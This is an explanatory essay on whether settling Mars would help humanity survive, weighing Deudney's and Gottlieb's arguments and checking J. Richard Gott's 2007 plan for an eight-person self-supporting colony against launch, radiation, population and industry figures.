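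According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney firmly denies in his 2020 book *Dark Skies* that becoming a multi-planetary species would help humanity survive. He prefers space projects that deal with problems on Earth. One of his main fears is that people who can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them toward it. He also expects settlement to weaken arms treaties and encourage totalitarian government on Earth. *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney* reports that he also worries that nobody could stop distant colonies from developing dangerous artificial intelligence.

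The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* answers that asteroids make poor weapons. An attacker would have to change an asteroid's path with great precision, often decades ahead, while astronomers on Earth tracked it. Making an asteroid miss Earth is much easier, because changing its arrival by a few minutes is enough. Nuclear bombs are also easier to hide and aim than asteroids. The article concedes that an industry that moved asteroids routinely could eventually make such attacks practical. It also criticizes Deudney for never comparing a future with settlements to one without them. That is fair, because if humanity stays on Earth, it still has nuclear weapons and has no one elsewhere to resettle the planet.

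Even so, the article cannot establish whether settlement would make war more or less common. In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) considers settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival, but wants rules to govern it in place first and doubts that governments will agree on them in time. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, argues that there is a serious risk such warnings will delay or prevent settlement.

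### Whether there is a duty to settle

Even if a colony would improve humanity's odds, people might have no duty to found one, or might have a duty not to. Stoner takes the second view. He argues that people should not damage an object of scientific interest if the damage threatens its value or if they could study it less invasively. Colonists would contaminate Mars, so he thinks people should not settle there.

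Gottlieb's 2019 reply compares Mars to an imagined pyramid that contains the best hope of a cure for cancer. Researchers can reach the cure only by destroying the pyramid and everything else in it. Gottlieb thinks most people would allow this even if success were unlikely, and that saving the human species matters more than curing cancer. In a second version, the pyramid holds only one ingredient of the cure, to represent Mars as a stop on the way to a better home. The analogy works only if Mars is the best hope for human survival, or an essential part of it. If shelters on Earth would protect humanity equally well, the analogy would not justify damaging Mars.

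Gottlieb claims to have shown only that settlement is permissible. To establish a duty, he says, someone would have to show that humanity ought to ensure its own long-term survival, and that settling Mars is among the feasible projects that would do most to achieve it. The first is hard to show because settling Mars would change which people are born. If humanity stayed on Earth, the colonists who never existed could not complain that anyone had made them worse off. The second requires a full comparison with other measures, such as reducing nuclear arsenals, and nobody has made one. Even if both were shown, it would be unclear how much of the duty falls on people alive today. Gottlieb still favours an early start, and compares delay to waiting until one is dying to buy health insurance.

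People who accept the insurance claim still disagree about timing. In *What Should We Risk to Settle Space?*, a 2025 Undark podcast, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith said a backup for humanity was the one argument for settlement she accepted. But she thought a real backup would take generations to build, and saw no need to rush. In her view, a race to settle space could provoke conflict on Earth. She also worried that colonists might accept many deaths in childbirth or place less value on disabled lives, and she would rather back up a humanity that kept its progress on human rights. The biologist Tiffany Vora, who argued for settlement, stressed its benefits for science and human development, and thought humanity might have a long-term future on Earth alone.

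Gott's case against waiting applies here too, since Weinersmith's patience makes sense only if later generations will still be able to go.

In *Pathways to Exploration*, a 2014 study of human spaceflight, a US National Research Council committee agreed that a viable settlement would improve humanity's odds, but said nobody yet knew whether one could survive independently. Except for dangers that would leave nobody on Earth, the committee thought reducing the harm here was far more plausible than moving a self-sustaining population elsewhere.

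The committee classed survival, along with the desire to explore, as an "aspirational" reason for human spaceflight. Of the reasons it considered, only these two required sending people, since other programs could also serve goals such as economic growth or national security. No single reason seemed to justify the cost and danger, but the committee judged that the aspirational reasons and practical benefits together supported continuing. It recommended landing people on Mars as the long-term goal, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars over several decades. It left open whether anyone could ever live there without help from Earth.

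## Gott's plan for a Mars colony

Gott thinks that people could live on Mars without help from Earth, and that NASA could send them there without a larger budget. His 2007 paper includes a plan for founding a self-supporting colony within 45 years. He gave human spaceflight an even chance of lasting that much longer. To be cautious, he assumed that the program would get no more money and lift no more weight into orbit than it had in the previous 45 years. He then checked whether that weight would be enough for the colony.

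### The tonnage budget

Gott counted only NASA's Saturn V rockets and Space Shuttles, leaving out smaller rockets and everything the Soviet Union, Russia and China had launched. He used a ratio from the engineer Robert Zubrin, a leading campaigner for Mars settlement, to convert weight in low Earth orbit into weight on Mars. For every 140 tons in orbit, 28.6 tons reach the Martian surface. Most of the rest is propellant.

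| Item | Calculation | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn V launches | 13 × 127 | 1,651 |
| Shuttle launches | 115 × 77 | 8,855 |
| Total in low Earth orbit | 1,651 + 8,855 | 10,506 |
| Equivalent on Mars | 10,506 × 28.6/140 | 2,146 |
| Colony | 8 people × 50 | 400 |
| Two crew transports, two emergency return vehicles | Zubrin's estimate | 101 |
| Total needed on Mars | 400 + 101 | 501 |

By these figures, NASA had already lifted more than four times the weight the colony needs. Gilster reports that Gott raised the 2,146-ton figure to 2,304 tons in his 2009 note, an increase that matches ten more Shuttle flights.

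He also worked out how NASA could do this with the Ares V, a rocket it was then planning. The Ares V would lift 130 tons into orbit, enough to put 26.6 tons on Mars. Gott allowed 11 years to develop it, which left 34 years for launches. Earth and Mars are well placed for a launch about every two years, and he thought NASA could prepare four rockets each time, for a total of 68 launches and 1,808 tons on Mars. The first launches would carry supplies and robots to assemble them, and people would follow later. There would even be enough capacity to repeat the Apollo landings, which he equated to sending 311 tons to Mars.

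Gott's figure of 77 tons per Shuttle launch cannot refer to cargo. According to ESA's *Shuttle technical facts*, the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, weighed 78 tons empty and could take 24.3 tons of cargo to low orbit. Gott doesn't explain his figure, which is close to the orbiter's empty weight and equals the maximum load of the Shuttle-C, a cargo version NASA designed but never built.

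According to Scientific American, the Shuttles launched 3,513,638 pounds of cargo over 135 flights, an average of 11.8 metric tons per flight. At that average, the 115 flights in Gott's table carried about 1,360 tons. His total in orbit falls to about 3,010 tons, and the equivalent on Mars falls to 615. The colony still fits, but with a margin of 23% instead of a factor of four, and the repeat of Apollo no longer fits.

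Gott could reply that NASA also paid to lift the orbiters, and that a rocket with the same engines and no orbiter could have carried cargo instead. The Ares V was largely based on this idea. His figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of lifting power, but using that power for cargo requires a new rocket.

Gott accounts for money only by assuming that future spending would match past spending. The Shuttle program alone cost an estimated $209 billion. A Mars program would have to pay for rockets as well as habitats, power plants and landers that nobody has built. The heaviest vehicle anyone has landed on Mars, the rover Perseverance, weighs about one ton, while Gott's plan requires landing more than 25 tons at a time. His calculation is good evidence that NASA could lift the weight, but the cost of the colony itself remains unknown.

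### Founders, site and radiation

The eight founders would go to Mars to stay. Gott's main reason is that astronauts improve humanity's chances of survival by being on Mars, so bringing them home would defeat the purpose. Davies (2007) also proposed one-way trips in *A One-Way Ticket To Mars*, predicting a colony before the end of the century once people realized how much they could save by cutting out the return journey.

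In 1997 Gott outlined the plan by asking whether eight people with 30 years of supplies could build a habitat for themselves and their 16 children out of local materials, and whether those children could then enlarge it for 32 grandchildren with nothing more from Earth. By 2007 he was calculating how fast the colony would grow. With four children per couple, each generation would be twice as large as the last, so 8 people would become about 8,000 after ten generations of 30 years and about 8 million after ten more. Gott pointed out that 49 countries had higher fertility than this at the time.

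But the calculation assumes that every child grows up and has a family of the same size. After 300 years, the colony would have about 460 people if an average of three children per couple did so, and 21 if only 2.2 did.

Gott prefers Mars because it has an atmosphere, water ice and all the chemicals needed for life. He would skip the Moon, which Gilster describes as too hostile for a colony. *On the habitability of the moon and mars* argues instead that the critical factor is a reliable and continuous source of energy. Parts of the Moon's poles do well by that standard, because the Sun shines there for most of the year, while dust storms on Mars can dim the sunlight for weeks. A nuclear reactor would solve that problem on either world, but it would not supply carbon and nitrogen, which crops need and which are scarce in lunar soil. Gott's preference is therefore reasonable for a colony that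 has to feed itself.

Radiation is a serious problem on Mars because the planet has thin air and no global magnetic field. Gott estimates that the eight-month voyage would expose each settler to 0.4 sieverts (a unit of radiation's effect on the body). He suggests settling in a low place such as Hellas, a deep basin where the air is thickest and the average dose outdoors is about 0.15 sieverts a year. People born there would live ten metres underground, where they would be as well protected as at sea level on Earth, and would spend less than 31 hours a week outside.

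That is 18% of their time, so their dose would be about 0.03 sieverts a year. Gott takes each sievert to shorten life by three years on average. Every year on Mars therefore costs 0.09 years, and life expectancy *E* satisfies

*E* = 77.1 − 0.09*E*,

where 77.1 years is the US figure he starts from. The answer is 70.7 years. Gott calls this a worthy sacrifice if it helps the species last longer.

NASA's Curiosity rover has since measured about 0.23 sieverts a year in Gale Crater, which sits higher than the floor of Hellas. Even at that dose, the same routine would give a life expectancy of 68, so his estimate has held up fairly well for adults. It is less reliable for children and fetuses, who are more sensitive to radiation. A colonist following his plan would receive about 2.1 sieverts over a lifetime, more than three times NASA's career limit for astronauts.

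### Whether eight people are enough

The descendants of eight founders would soon have only close relatives to marry. Gott would therefore send frozen eggs and sperm to add genetic diversity. Some evidence suggests that reproductive cells survive storage in space. In 2021 the Japanese biologist Teruhiko Wakayama and his colleagues reported that healthy mice had been born from freeze-dried sperm stored for almost six years on the International Space Station.

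Frozen cells cannot work, though, and the best-known estimate of a minimum population depends on how much work settlers can do. In 2020 the French engineer Jean-Marc Salotti compared the hours of work settlers would need to keep themselves alive with the hours they would have available. In a larger group, each person spends less time on shared tasks, such as running a power plant or making glass. He concluded that a settlement cut off from Earth would need at least 110 people.

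A team at George Mason University reached a much lower number in 2023 by simulating individual settlers who differed in skills and personality and had to cope with accidents and stress. The team found that 22 people could be enough to sustain a settlement for 28 years. But the simulated settlers received regular supplies from Earth, so 22 is a minimum for an outpost, not for a self-supporting colony.

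Gott's budget comes to 62.6 tons per settler, including transport. The table applies that figure to the larger populations.

| Founders | Tons needed on Mars | Share of Gott's 2,146 tons | Share of the 615 tons based on Shuttle cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Gott) | 501 | 23% | 81% |
| 22 (George Mason) | 1,378 | 64% | 224% |
| 110 (Salotti) | 6,889 | 321% | 1,120% |

If Salotti is right, the colony would not fit into the budget even with Gott's generous figure for the Shuttle. Salotti's number depends on guesses about how long each task takes. Better machines could lower it a good deal, but they would have to lower it to 34 for the colony to fit.

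A small group is also vulnerable to bad luck and quarrels. In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island with six Polynesian men and a number of women. Ten years later only one of the fifteen men was still alive, and most of the others had been murdered. The community survived and grew to nearly 200 by 1856, which gives Gott's plan some support, but Pitcairn, unlike Mars, had fertile soil and breathable air.

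### What fifty tons would have to include

Gott took the figure of 50 tons per person from Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who designed cities in open space. The first colony in O'Neill's 1977 book, which Gott cites, would have weighed 3.5 million tons and housed 10,000 people. About 86% of that weight was radiation shielding, according to The Space Review's *What future for intelligent life in space?*, leaving 49 tons per person for everything else.

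*The Colonization of Space* (O'Neill 1974) breaks down the mass of an earlier version of the design, which had 500,000 tons for 10,000 people, again 50 tons each. Soil, rock and construction materials made up 420,000 tons, water another 50,000, and machines and tools 800. Eight people's share of the machines and tools would be about 640 kilograms.

Gott's settlers could do better than that, because Mars has its own soil and rock. Leaving those behind would free more than 300 of their 400 tons for equipment. But O'Neill thought that even 10,000 people would be too few for a wide variety of manufacturing, and he planned to bring small, light parts from Earth. He thought a much smaller project would effectively be a space station, which might keep itself running but could not build the larger colonies that were to follow.

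The Space Review raised the same difficulty in its 2007 article on Gott's deadline. Companies on Earth divide production among thousands of sites worldwide, and many factories stop when a delivery is late. Colonists would have to fit the same processes into a compact, low-waste system that a few people could run and repair. The article called this the main obstacle to a lasting settlement. It cited early signs of a solution, including a 3D printer that could copy itself, but said such machines were unlikely to become part of everyday life soon.

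Printers cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2007, and hobbyists can now buy one for a few hundred. But a printer still needs motors, computer chips and purified materials that its owner has to buy, and each of these comes from a long chain of other factories.

A stockpile could postpone the problem, since chips weigh very little and a few tons of spares might keep eight people going for decades. But Gott also wants the colony to grow, and after 300 years his 400 tons would amount to 50 kilograms for each of 8,000 people. Long before then, the colonists would have to make nearly everything themselves. Gott doesn't explain how they would acquire the industry to do this, which is the largest gap in his plan.

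### Air, food and children

The closest test of eight people living in a sealed world was Biosphere 2, a set of linked greenhouses in Arizona covering more than a hectare. Eight volunteers lived there from 1991 to 1993. They grew most of their food but were often hungry. Soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it, and the managers had to pump in more after oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%.

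Engineers have done better with smaller systems. In 2018 Chinese volunteers, taking turns in crews of four, finished 370 days in a sealed laboratory in Beijing that recycled about 98% of its materials. The International Space Station now recovers about 98% of its water, but its crews still eat food from Earth.

Settlers on Mars would not need a perfectly sealed habitat, since they could use the planet's ice and air to replace what they lost. Gott told DW that they could get oxygen from the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. NASA has shown that this works with an instrument on the Perseverance rover, which made 122 grams of oxygen on Mars between 2021 and 2023, enough for one person to breathe for about three and a half hours. Scaling that up looks like ordinary engineering, but growing all of a colony's food year after year is further from anything people have done.

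Much less is known about having children. No mammal has given birth in space, according to a 2025 Undark podcast. Researchers have flown pregnant rats in space and brought them back to Earth before labor. The rats needed twice as many of one kind of contraction, possibly because their muscles had weakened. Astronauts in orbit lose about 1% of their hip-bone density a month, and the biologist Kelly Weinersmith wondered whether a woman's hips would survive childbirth on Mars. She also worried about perchlorates, chemicals in Martian dust that disrupt the thyroid hormones a fetus needs to develop its nervous system.

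When DW asked about bone loss, Gott answered that weightlessness causes it and that Mars has gravity. He is right about the cause, but Martian gravity is only 38% of Earth's, and nobody knows whether that is enough. The only people who have lived in partial gravity are the Apollo astronauts, who spent at most about three days on the Moon. If children can't develop normally on Mars, the colony will die out with its founders. Researchers could learn a good deal by breeding mice for several generations in a rotating laboratory in orbit, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a colony.

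### Rockets and plans in 2026

In September 2009 a committee under the aerospace engineer Norman Augustine found that NASA's planned budget was too small for human exploration to continue "in any meaningful way", as Mail & Guardian's *Fly me to Mars. One-way* (2009) reported. The following year the Obama administration cancelled the Ares V, the rocket in Gott's plan, before it had flown. The committee's finding counts against Gott's assumption that ordinary funding would suffice, because the budget was too small even for plans that began with a return to the Moon and did not include a colony on Mars.

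NASA's replacement, the Space Launch System, lifts about 95 tons into low orbit. Gott's colony would need 2,452 tons there by Zubrin's ratio, which would take 26 launches. The rocket has flown twice, in November 2022 and April 2026. At that pace, 26 launches would take more than 80 years.

SpaceX's Starship, in testing since 2023, could change this calculation completely. SpaceX wants both stages to be reusable, and says a Starship that refuels in orbit will be able to land about 100 tons on Mars. Six landings would then deliver everything in Gott's budget, and about 70 would be enough for Salotti's 110 people. According to Undark, Elon Musk wanted to send hundreds of thousands of people or more, and to have a self-sustaining settlement in about 20 years.

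In February 2026 Musk said SpaceX had shifted its focus from Mars to a city on the Moon, which he thought might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for Mars. One of his reasons was that ships can leave for the Moon every few days but for Mars only every 26 months. NASA is also putting the Moon first, under a presidential order of December 2025 that calls for a landing by 2028 and the beginnings of a permanent outpost by 2030. China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and to build a research station there with Russia in the following decade. Neither the United States nor China has set a date for a self-supporting colony on Mars.

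A Moon base would give engineers practice with power, recycling and construction, and a crew in trouble could be home in days. But it could also use up the money and time that Gott wants to spend on Mars, and he would consider it a poor substitute if it depended on supply ships.

Twenty of Gott's 45 years have passed, and the period ends in 2051. If another heavy rocket took 11 years to prepare and then flew four times every two years, as he proposed for the Ares V, it could still land about 745 tons by then. That would be enough for the eight settlers and 501 tons in his plan, but the first children born on Mars would still be young at the deadline.
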